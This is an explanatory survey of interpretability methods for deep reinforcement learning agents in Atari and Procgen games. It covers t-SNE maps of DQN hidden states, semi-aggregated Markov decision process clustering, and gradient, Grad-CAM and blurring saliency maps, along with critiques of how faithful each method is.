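# Feature visualization and saliency studies of Atari and Procgen agents

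## What is a game-playing network, and what would count as explaining it?

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Video games became a standard test for such agents after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained one network design on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The network received the screen image, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the set of possible moves, but not the rules. It beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

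A high score doesn't show what a game-playing network has learned. That knowledge is stored in a million or more numerical weights that no person wrote. From 2015 on, researchers tried to make some of it visible by drawing heatmaps over the screen, mapping the network's internal states in two dimensions, and generating images that activate single neurons. Other researchers then tested the resulting explanations by altering the games or the networks, and many popular ones failed.

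### Reward, value and policy

At each time step the agent receives an observation (here, an image of the screen), takes an action and gets a reward, which in Atari games is normally the change in score. The agent's *policy* is its mapping from observations to probabilities over actions. Training looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward in the long run, with one qualification: later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k times its face value, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of all rewards still to come is the *return*:

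R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a player can go left or right. Going left earns one point after two steps, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. Going right earns one point at each of steps four, five and six, so its return is 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶, or about 1.78. These are the *Q-values* of the two actions. An action's Q-value is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. The *value* of the situation is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. If the policy goes right three times in four, the value is 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 1.78, or about 1.54.

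With γ at 0.5, the same sums give 0.25 for left and 0.11 for right, so left becomes the better choice. An explanation of why an agent prefers one move to another therefore has to include the discount factor.

### Two kinds of agent

Most of the early studies examined DeepMind's 2015 version of the deep Q-network, or DQN. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a summary of that work, reports that the network outperformed previous machine learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games.

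The network's input is a stack of the four latest frames, each turned grey, then shrunk and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels. Mnih and colleagues had already settled on this preprocessing in 2013. Four frames show which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot.

The stack passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly it responds at each place. A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels in the first layer, 64 of 4 by 4 in the second, and 64 of 3 by 3 in the third. The third layer produces 64 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Those 3,136 numbers feed a layer of 512 units, each connected to all of them, and the 512 units feed one output per action, which is that action's estimated Q-value. The agent takes the action with the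 largest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The 512-unit layer has attracted a lot of attention because everything the network uses to compare actions has to pass through it. However, it has no built-in spatial layout, so its activity is harder to relate to places on the screen than that of the convolutional maps.

DQN's Q-values are estimates, and they can be poor. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's estimates in six Atari games with the returns that the trained agents went on to collect. The estimates were consistently too high, and in some games far too high. Explaining a Q-value therefore means explaining the network's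 estimate, which need not match the agent's real prospects in the game. If every Q-value is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same and so does the agent's behaviour.

An actor-critic agent outputs a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the current state's value (the critic). In A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the two outputs share every layer except the last. The policy side produces one number per action, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The agent then picks an action at random according to these probabilities.

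During training, an action's probability goes up if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and down if it leads to less. A2C is the same method with its parallel copies running in step. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of updates. All of these methods can produce the same kind of network.

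After training, the critic's value estimate plays no part in choosing moves, so deleting that output would not change how the agent plays. A heatmap of what drives the value estimate may still be informative, because the policy uses the same shared layers, but it is indirect evidence about the agent's actions.

### The Atari games

Nearly all Atari research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects a learning program to an emulated console (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the joystick allows 18 actions. Researchers usually train a new network for each game. They can use the same design each time, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

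Four games come up again and again:

- In Breakout the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each broken brick scores, and missing the ball costs a life.
- Pong is table tennis with two paddles. A player scores when the ball gets past the opponent.
- In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. Surfacing with a diver aboard refills the air; surfacing without one costs a life.
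- In Amidar the player walks along the lines of a grid, filling in boxes by covering all their sides, while enemies patrol the same lines.

Breakout is famous in this field for the tunnel. Kumaran and Hassabis described how DQN learned to dig through one end of the wall so that the ball could get behind it. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the bricks, breaking one after another while the paddle has nothing to do and no life is at risk. Digging takes time before it brings a burst of points, so the agent faces a larger version of the choice between left and right in the example above. DQN's training counted every positive reward as 1, so the higher value of the upper bricks in the real game cannot be what taught it to dig.

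The original Arcade Learning Environment is fully deterministic, so a game always starts in the same state and the same moves always lead to the same result. This matters a great deal for explanation because, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a program can score highly by memorizing a good sequence of moves, without learning to respond to what is on the screen. They recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous move instead of the one the agent just picked. This disrupts memorized sequences, but the agent is still trained and tested on the same game, with the same layouts and colours.

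### Procgen and CoinRun

Machine learning researchers normally test a system on data it wasn't trained on. Procedural generation lets them do the same with games, because a program builds each level at random from a set of rules and can keep producing new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game and the first of the Procgen games. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond pits, saws and moving enemies that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only reward, and the level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 steps.

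The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the value of a state is easy to interpret as the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it will take. A good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps. With the discount factor of 0.999, a coin 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. With 0.99, the discount factor in the A3C experiments, it would keep less than 1%.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even with 16,000.

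The Procgen Benchmark extended the idea to 16 games, including CoinRun, all with 64 by 64 pixel colour images and 15 possible actions. Its version of CoinRun leaves out the character's speed, which the original painted onto the image, and this difference matters when comparing studies. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented the benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels to imitate the way Atari agents learn. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over.

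This experiment shows that competent-looking play is weak evidence of general skill when an agent is tested on the levels it trained on. It does not prove that any given Atari agent has memorized its game, since it used Procgen games, and Atari training usually includes some randomness in the agent's own moves. The same problem affects explanations of what a network has learned. On a fixed level, "an enemy is approaching" and "this is the spot where jumping worked last time" apply to the same screens, so someone who looks only at those screens cannot tell which of the two the network has picked up. Random levels make it possible to tell, because the two descriptions no longer always apply to the same screens.

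### Three questions about a trained agent

Researchers have no agreed way of classifying explanations of such agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) proposes classifying them by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of moves, or a single action. For agents that play from pixels, it helps to classify explanations instead by the kind of fact they are meant to establish. There are at least three kinds, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

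A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that scores how much each region affects a chosen output of the network. The map depends on which output is chosen. For example, a Seaquest agent might have a Q-value of 5.0 for going up and 4.8 for going down, and covering the score display might lower both by 1. A heatmap for either Q-value will highlight the score display, but a heatmap for the difference between them will not, because the difference is still 0.2 and the submarine still goes up. Both maps are correct, but only the second shows which regions affect the choice between up and down.

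*What does the network represent inside?* This question concerns the hidden layers. A *feature* is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often close to a single channel, that responds to something in the image. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) observes that in Seaquest a few pixels show whether a diver is aboard, which determines whether the submarine refills its air or loses a life when it surfaces. Two screens that look almost identical therefore call for opposite moves, so a network that plays well should distinguish them somewhere in its hidden layers. Finding a feature that tracks divers would not show how the agent uses it, because information can be present in a hidden layer and barely affect the output.

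An explanation of why an agent acts as it does has to hold beyond the current frame. "The submarine surfaced because its air was low" implies that it would have stayed down with a full tank and everything else unchanged. The natural test is a counterfactual intervention, in which we change only the air supply and watch what the agent does. The Arcade Learning Environment helps a little because it can save and restore the exact state of a game, though altering single objects takes extra work.

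A plausible picture can be wrong about which pixels matter, what the network represents, and why the agent acts as it does. A Breakout heatmap that highlights the ball looks right because human players watch the ball. But the ball is also a small bright patch on a dark background, so a method that reacts to sharp edges would highlight it whatever the network computed. Even if the ball's pixels do matter, the network may not represent the ball's position. In skilled play the paddle is usually somewhere underneath the ball, so a handful of frames will not show whether a unit follows the ball, the paddle or the two together. And if the network does track the ball, and the agent sends it up a tunnel through the bricks, the agent might be aiming for a gap wherever one appears, or it might be repeating moves that have worked in this familiar arrangement of bricks. The footage would look the same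 in both cases, and the heatmap might too, but moving the tunnel would help to tell them apart.

Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how well an explanation reflects what the network computes, as opposed to how sensible it looks to a person. The distinction matters especially for games, because viewers know the rules and supply their own reasons for what the agent does.

The difficulty remains with random levels, because they separate only the things that the designers chose to randomize. CoinRun varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs to the right-hand end can earn the same reward on every training level. Running right would be a *shortcut*, a habit that earns reward in training but is not the intended task. Scores on ordinary CoinRun levels, even new ones, would not reveal it.

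## What do two-dimensional maps of a DQN's hidden states show?

DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* article on DQN included a map of the network's hidden states in Space Invaders. The researchers recorded activity in the network's 512-unit hidden layer during two hours of the agent's play and half an hour of a person's, then plotted each game state as a dot on a plane. States that produce similar activity in the layer tend to be close together. The human and agent dots overlapped and formed similar patterns, which suggested to the researchers that the network's representation also works for play other than its own.

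A two-dimensional map of hidden states covers thousands of states at once, while a saliency heatmap covers one. But the map is easy to misread, because some of the patterns in it come from the method used to draw it.

### How t-SNE draws a map

The method is t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It starts from the distances between points in the original space (here, lists of 512 activations) and turns them into similarities. The similarity of point j to point i is

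p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summing over every k other than i.

The probability p(j|i) is the chance of drawing point j as a neighbour of point i when neighbours are drawn according to a bell curve centred on i. The algorithm sets the curve's width, σᵢ, separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This number is a setting called the perplexity and usually lies between 5 and 50. The algorithm then combines the probabilities in the two directions into one number per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

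On the map, the similarity qᵢⱼ of two dots is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), which falls off more slowly with distance than a bell curve does. The slower fall-off makes up for a lack of room. A point in many dimensions can have far more moderately distant neighbours than fit around a dot on a plane, so t-SNE lets them sit further out, and gaps open up between groups. The dots start in random positions, and the algorithm moves them step by step to reduce the cost

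C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

t-SNE penalizes placing similar states far apart much more than placing dissimilar states close together. It therefore prioritizes keeping close neighbours together over preserving larger distances.

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) used artificial data to show how t-SNE maps can mislead. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two appeared about the same size, because σᵢ adapts to the local density. When one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, some perplexity settings made all the distances look equal. Five hundred points of pure noise formed convincing clumps at a perplexity of 2.

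Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that the strength of the clustering can't always be inferred from the map. In one of its examples, the points are nearly equidistant from each other, yet the map splits them into two obvious groups. So if a DQN sharply separates two kinds of state, a t-SNE map will probably show it, but a gap on the map is poor evidence that the network separates the states on either side.

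### Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

Zahavy and colleagues used such maps to study strategy. For each of three games, they trained a DQN, let it play, and recorded the 512 activations in 120,000 states. They reduced the 512 dimensions to 50 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and then to two with t-SNE. They coloured each state's dot by features hand-programmed for each game, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left. Clicking on a dot showed its screen image. They looked for regions where the dots had something in common and followed the agent's path from region to region.

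Colouring the map makes this interpretation more reliable than reading an uncoloured one, because t-SNE is not given the oxygen or diver labels when it places the points. If the states with a diver aboard gather in one region, their activations are probably similar. But consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so they tend to stay together on the map whatever the network has learned. A map of an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from this similarity between frames alone, but the group's 2016 papers do not include one.

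In Breakout, Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent digs a tunnel on the left side of the wall. The ball is heading for the tunnel in one, on the right in another, and bouncing back off the bricks in the third. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, and the value estimate rose as the bricks in the way disappeared. Play then moved through a single point on the map to clusters where the ball is above or just below the wall. Tunnel digging looks like what reinforcement learning researchers call an option or a skill, which is a stretch of behaviour with a definite start and end.

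One of the high-value clusters exists because an emulator bug sometimes lets the ball through a nearly finished tunnel. A ball above an unbroken wall is visible on the screen, so a network could distinguish these frames by their pixels and learn from experience that many points follow. The cluster therefore isn't enough to support Zahavy and colleagues' interpretation that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels.

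The Seaquest agent scored only about 5,000 points, against 100,000 for human experts, and the map helps to explain why. The map's states divided by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver, so the network does register the few pixels that determine whether surfacing refills the oxygen or loses a life. When oxygen ran low, the agent surfaced if it had a diver, and otherwise rose close to the surface and stayed under. However, its value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and did not rise when it had a diver aboard. The agent never collected more than two divers and never explored the bottom of the screen. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but rescuing divers earns points only when the player surfaces with six, and DQN's training shrinks that large bonus by capping every reward at 1.

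In Pacman, each cluster had its own pattern of remaining dots and its own part of the maze. The agent collected the four bonus items in a fixed order (bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left) and at very regular times. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a policy based on location, but a memorized route through a deterministic game would look much the same. The capped rewards also affected value estimates here, which were low for states with a visible bonus box worth 100 points.

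The maps were also useful for debugging. At the start of a game, there are no earlier frames to complete the four-frame stack, so DQN fills the gaps with zeros. Zahavy and colleagues found that these initial states sat in zones of their own and had wrong value estimates, while the final states of a game correctly gathered in one zone. The finding about value estimates is well supported, because anyone can check an estimate against the rewards that follow it without relying on the map's layout. They suggested repeating the first frame instead of using zeros. They also used saliency maps to argue that the network relies on the score display.

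### From clusters to a model of play

All of this required a lot of inspection by eye. The group tried to automate it the same year, first in *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), which they described as work in progress, and then more fully in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016). Baram and colleagues conceded that no quantitative evidence supported the earlier claim to have observed skills.

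Their tool is the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process describes a game by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. For an Atari game, the full description is far too big to read, so the SAMDP replaces single states with clusters of states, and single joystick actions with skills that last many frames.

Baram and colleagues described each state by its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and the DQN's value estimate, then grouped the states with a variant of K-means. Ordinary K-means picks K centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. The variant assigns each state to the cluster whose centre is closest to a window of consecutive states, taken together. With w = 2, the window contains the state, the two before it and the two after it. Using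 a window prevents a single stray frame from briefly switching the assigned cluster.

A skill is then a move from one cluster to another, beginning when play enters cluster i and ending when it reaches cluster j. From the recorded games, Baram and colleagues measured how often play went from i to j, how many frames it took on average (k), and how much discounted reward the agent earned on the way. They ignored visits of only a frame or so and dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1.

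This invented example has three Seaquest clusters and a discount factor γ of 0.99. After losing a life, the submarine restarts at the surface, where its oxygen tank refills.

| From | To | Probability | Frames (k) | γ^k | Reward on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, no diver | Hunting, diver aboard | 0.75 | 69 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Hunting, no diver | Refuelling | 0.25 | 69 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Hunting, diver aboard | Refuelling | 1 | 69 | 0.50 | 4 |
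| Refuelling | Hunting, no diver | 1 | 22 | 0.80 | 0 |

The value of a cluster is the reward earned before leaving it plus the discounted value of wherever play goes next. Call the three values N (no diver), D (diver aboard) and F (refuelling):

N = 4 + 0.5 × (0.75D + 0.25F)

D = 4 + 0.5F

F = 0.8N

The solution is N = 7.33, D = 6.93 and F = 5.87. In matrix form, with r for the rewards and P for the transition probabilities, this is

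v = (I − γ^k P)⁻¹ r,

where each entry of P carries the discount for its own skill. All three papers that use the SAMDP print a plus sign in place of the minus. That cannot be right, since in this example it would give refuelling a value of −1.9 in a game with no negative rewards.

The values also show which move is best. From "hunting, no diver", picking up a diver is worth 4 + 0.5 × 6.93 = 7.47 and running out of air is worth 4 + 0.5 × 5.87 = 6.93, so the *greedy* choice is to pick up a diver.

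Different numbers of clusters and window lengths give different models. Baram and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7, and scored each model on four criteria:

- Value error is the distance between the SAMDP's values and the DQN's own estimates averaged over each cluster, divided by the size of the latter. If the DQN's averages in the example were 7.0, 7.2 and 5.5, the error would be about 5%.
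- Inertia is the sum of squared distances between the states and their cluster centres, so compact clusters score well.
- The intensity factor compares how often play stays inside a cluster with how often it leaves, and favours long stays.
- Entropy, −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, where |Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i, is low when each cluster nearly always leads to the same next one. In the example only "hunting, no diver" adds to it, because it has two exits.

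These criteria conflict. A longer window keeps play inside each cluster for longer but makes the clusters less compact. To choose a model, the researchers ranked all the models on each of the four criteria, then moved down the four rankings together, one place at a time, until one model had appeared in all of them.

For Breakout, the chosen model recovered the tunnel-digging skill without anyone drawing cluster boundaries by hand. Most clusters led to only a few others.

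### Does the network contain a model of the game?

To check their chosen model, Baram and colleagues built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none beat it on any criterion. They also found that the SAMDP's values were close to the DQN's. In most clusters, the agent earned more reward in games where it made the greedy choice more often, and the greedy policy resembled the best games more than the worst.

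They also tried an "eject button", which stops a game once the agent's moves between clusters look more like those of its low-scoring games than its high-scoring ones. They built the model on 100 games and tested it on 60 others. In Breakout, the average score was 293 points over all test games and 400 over the games that the button did not stop. The same averages were 5,641 and 6,780 in Seaquest, and 230 and 241 in Pacman. The average rose because the button removed bad games from it, not because the agent played better, though the group called this a performance gain. The result does show that the model can predict, on new games, when play is going badly.

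The group concluded from this evidence that DQN learns an "internal model" of the game without being trained to do so. They cited a control theory principle that, under certain conditions, a system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict the dynamics of what it controls. The longer version of *Graying the black box* calls this claim the main observation, but the 2016 ICML conference version doesn't include it.

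The evidence does not support the claim that the network has an internal model, in the ordinary sense of something inside it that computes what will happen next. The researchers calculated the SAMDP's transition probabilities by counting what happened in the recorded games. The network supplied only the value estimates and the activations used to make the map. Even the clusters reflect the activations only indirectly, because the algorithm grouped points by their t-SNE coordinates, which have the distortions described above. The researchers also tried clustering the activations directly, but chose the map coordinates because they were fast and gave "nice results". The value estimate was the third coordinate used for clustering, so the clusters would be expected to differ in value.

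The comparison with random clusters is also weak. K-means minimizes inertia, and the time window encourages long stays in one cluster, so almost any sensible clustering would beat one that scatters neighbouring frames at random. Clusters of raw screen images, or of an untrained network's activations, would have been a fairer baseline. Agreement between the two sets of values mostly shows that the DQN's estimates fit the rewards it goes on to collect. Sparse transitions are expected from an agent that mostly repeats one route in a deterministic game.

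Baram and colleagues warned that the skills they identified depend on the clustering and inherit its artefacts. The clusters, in turn, depend heavily on how states are represented. In a small maze example from Zahavy and colleagues, an agent has to fetch a ball and carry it back along an overlapping route. Clusters based only on the agent's position mixed up the two trips, but when the researchers mirrored the coordinates of the return trip, the clusters matched the two skills. A DQN's hidden layer may well do something similar by separating situations that look alike, as the Seaquest divers suggest. Such a representation would be useful, but it would not be a model that predicts what comes next. To find such a model, researchers could test whether the activations in one state, together with the chosen action, determine what happens in the game several frames later, and whether the network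 uses that information to pick a move.

It is also unclear how much such diagrams help other people. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* that Zahavy and colleagues had not tested their interface on users. They built a related diagram by clustering compressed screen images instead of hidden states. Nine people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried to match a clip of Atari play to one of six agents. They did not do significantly better with the diagram than with full animations, though only a very large difference would have been detectable in a sample this small.

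### Clusters in Procgen agents

Procgen states that mean the same thing can look quite different, so they can be used to test whether a network groups states by meaning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (2022) built clustering into an agent trained on 200 CoinRun levels and found meaningful groups after splitting each cluster by the agent's most probable action.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, wanted an alternative to t-SNE because its maps are unstable. Their t-SNE map of about 25,000 CoinRun states changed drastically when they removed half of the states, and also when they changed the random seed.

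Their replacement is a small network that learns, alongside the policy, to place each state on a plane. Like t-SNE, it is trained to match similarities on the plane to similarities among the original activations. A second component keeps eight reference points on the plane and groups states into clusters by their nearest reference point. The policy receives the state's cluster number as an extra input. Agents trained this way scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents.

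After training, the same state always lands in the same place, even if other states are removed or the plot's seed changes. This shows only that the trained network is a fixed function. A second agent trained from scratch might divide the game up differently.

A bigger problem is that the clustering is part of the training. Zhang and colleagues wanted to learn whether reinforcement learning produces such clusters by itself, but their extra training objectives also affect the policy's own activations and, as they acknowledge, make the clusters denser. Their t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun showed no clear clusters. The agent may still have clusters that the map didn't show, so it is unclear how much of the clustering comes from PPO and how much from the added module.

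Their best evidence that the groups are not just groups of similar images comes from comparing trained and untrained versions of the network on 50,000 states:

| Game | Chance of changing cluster at each step, untrained → trained | Average pixel distance from the cluster's mean image, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.28 → 0.11 | 77 → 100 |
| Jumper | 0.58 → 0.22 | 105 → 110 |
| Ninja | 0.27 → 0.27 | 88 → 142 |

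After training, the images within each cluster varied more, although the change in Jumper was small. The agent also stayed in a cluster for longer in FruitBot and Jumper, but not in Ninja.

The researchers could describe most clusters in a sentence. In one Ninja cluster, for example, the agent walks along a ledge and gets ready to jump to a higher one. Fifteen paid evaluators watched clips sorted by cluster and mostly agreed that each cluster showed one consistent skill, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. However, the evaluators had no randomly sorted clips for comparison, so the ratings may partly reflect their willingness to see a pattern once someone had described it.

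In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot in a cave, and a radar in the corner of the screen shows the carrot's direction and distance. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some states in the "touching the carrot" clusters had no carrot in view, and suspected that the network was relying on the radar. When they erased the carrot from one image, the image stayed in its cluster. This fits their suspicion, but they tested only one frame and checked its cluster, not the agent's choice of move. Turning the radar's pointer and watching where the agent went would have been a more direct test.

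## How is a saliency map of an agent's decision computed?

Many saliency methods automatically alter one region of the screen at a time and record how much an output changes, such as a Q-value, a logit or the value estimate. Zhang and colleagues did a similar test once by hand when they erased the carrot from a Jumper frame and looked for a change inside the network. Other methods leave the image unchanged and compute saliency from the network's weights and activations. Saulières lists 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps, and in 15 of them the map comes from an attention mechanism built into the network. Most of the rest explain trained agents using gradients, alterations of the image, or special rules for passing an output back through the layers.

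### Gradients

The simplest score for a pixel is the derivative of an output with respect to the pixel's brightness. If the derivative is 0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003. For very small changes to the current frame s₀, a Q-value behaves like a linear function,

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀,

and the map shows the size of each entry of w. The table of derivatives for all outputs is the Jacobian, so researchers often call the result Jacobian saliency. It is cheap, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the whole map for one output.

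Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a version of DQN that splits each Q-value in two. After the convolutional layers, one stream of the network estimates the value V of the state, and another estimates an *advantage* A for each action, which says how good the action is compared with the others. The network then combines them:

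Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (the average of A over all actions).

One map shows |∇V(s)|, the size of the value's derivatives. The other shows |∇A(s, a*)|, where a* is the action with the largest advantage. In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the advantage map highlighted cars directly in front. The maps don't perfectly separate value from advantage, because the formula appears to use A before the network subtracts the average advantage. A region that raised every advantage equally would then appear in the second map without affecting any Q-value.

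Gradient maps tend to be noisy. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried them on several Breakout and Seaquest agents and found a lot of noise mixed in with the important objects. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest this is because the pixel change that raises an output fastest may have no physical meaning. For example, it can be a scatter of slightly brighter and darker dots that no event in the game would produce.

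Derivatives also describe only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a ball has brightness x = 0.8 and an output equals 2x, capped at 1. Slightly dimming the ball has no effect, so the derivative is 0, but removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. Later work on CoinRun used integrated gradients, which address this by averaging derivatives over a series of images between a baseline and the real one.

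### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies gradients to a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for image classifiers. Write Fᵏ for the map of activations that channel k produces, Z for the number of cells in that map, and y for the output to explain. Each channel gets a weight, which is the average derivative of y over all the cells, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels:

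αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Fᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖFᵏ).

The ReLU in Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the output. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, used it on A3C agents, taking an action's logit as the output to explain. They replaced ReLU with ELU, which turns negative sums into numbers between −1 and 0.

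A heatmap can show no finer detail than the layer it is computed from. Each of the 7 by 7 cells in a DQN's last convolutional layer responds to a patch of 36 by 36 pixels. Enlarging the grid to 84 by 84 pixels also shifts features away from the pixels that produced them. The centre of the top-left cell lands on pixel 6 in each direction, but the patch it responds to is centred near pixel 18. Such shifts may partly explain why Rosynski and colleagues found that maps from higher layers placed objects less precisely. Their best maps came from the first convolutional layer.

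Averaging the derivatives across positions causes another problem in games. The label "cat" doesn't depend on where the cat appears in a photograph, but the best move in a game can depend heavily on where the ball is. For example, a network might have a channel that detects the ball, where a ball on the left raises the logit for "go left" and a ball on the right lowers it by the same amount. The derivatives then average to zero, so the channel disappears from the heatmap even though it determines the move.

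Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, with the important objects dark and everything else bright, especially for poorly trained agents. In Seaquest, the maps never highlighted the oxygen bar or the collected divers. But they judged the maps by whether they highlighted what matters to a human player, so a dark oxygen bar could mean that the network ignored it, not that the map was wrong.

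A finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by the result of guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. If the heatmap is inverted, this multiplication removes the objects that guided backpropagation found.

### Blurring and masking

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change with a clearer meaning than a gradient, so they blurred the image around one pixel at a time. Let I be the current frame, B a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The mask is highest at the chosen pixel and falls off around it as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame I′ mixes the two images pixel by pixel:

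I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M.

If the mask peaks at 1, it drops to 0.61 at 5 pixels from its centre and to about 0.01 at 15. If full blurring would reduce a pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.1, the masked blur reduces it to 0.1 at the centre and to 0.37 at 5 pixels away.

The network then processes both frames. Greydanus and colleagues' agents are actor-critic networks, so there is one score for the policy's logits, π_u, and one for the value estimate, V:

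policy score = ½‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

value score = ½(V(I) − V(I′))².

The double bars in the policy score mean the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. For an 80-by-80-pixel input, Greydanus and colleagues blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra forward passes per frame. The method needs no access to the network's weights, so it works on any agent that accepts an image.

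A low score doesn't prove that a region is unimportant:

- Blurring hardly changes the middle of a large area of uniform colour, so such an area gets a score near zero whatever the network does with it.
- If the network can get the same information from two places, blurring either one alone may have no effect.
- These agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. A network that remembers where the ball was may barely need to see it now.

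A high score is also incomplete, because squaring hides whether the blur raised or lowered an output.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects instead. Their program finds objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for places that match. It then paints over one object with the background colour, which gives an altered state sₒ, and compares the Q-value of the chosen action:

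w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a).

A positive w marks a "good" object, one whose removal lowers the Q-value, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. Iyer and colleagues count 2k forward passes for k objects, though k + 1 would be enough, since the original frame needs only one. The map is easy to read because it consists of objects, but it can include only objects for which someone supplied a template. If an agent relied on an unexpected detail of the background, the map would not show it.

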